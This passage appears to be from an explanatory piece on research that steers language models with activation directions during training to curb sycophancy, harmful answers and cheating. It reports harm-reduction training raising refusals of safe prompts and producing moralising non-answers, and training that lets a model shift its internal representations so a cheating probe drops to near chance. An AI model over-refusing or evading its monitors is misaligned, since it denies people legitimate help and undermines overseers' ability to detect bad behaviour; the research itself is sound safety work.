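where ν measures how much that judgement depends on the direction. Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, while the model kept almost all the benchmark gains. The method also worked in models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same direction did fairly well, whereas filtering, adjusted rewards and prompts that requested the bad behaviour during training did little better than simply training less.

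Reducing harmful answers also increased over-refusal. In Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals other developers had removed, training with rewards based on a harm direction cut the harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but refusals of safe test prompts rose from 2% to between 14% and 20%. On safe prompts not used to select the models, refusals rose from 9% to 33% in Mistral and from 11% to 19% in Llama. With longer training, answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals that still scored as harmless.

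Training against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to represent the behaviour differently. This depended mostly on how training used the probe's score. When training used the score only to lower the reward for some answers, the original cheating probe stayed 87% to 90% accurate. When training also adjusted the activations directly to lower the score, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, little better than guessing. A newly fitted probe was 97% to 98% accurate. A developer who trains against a probe should therefore avoid adjusting activations directly to lower its score, and should fit a new probe afterwards using labelled examples of the behaviour that were not used in training.

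These are early results. Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models were roughly 300 times smaller than the largest current systems. Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher who commented for the article, said the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the effort of finding and interpreting the right directions.
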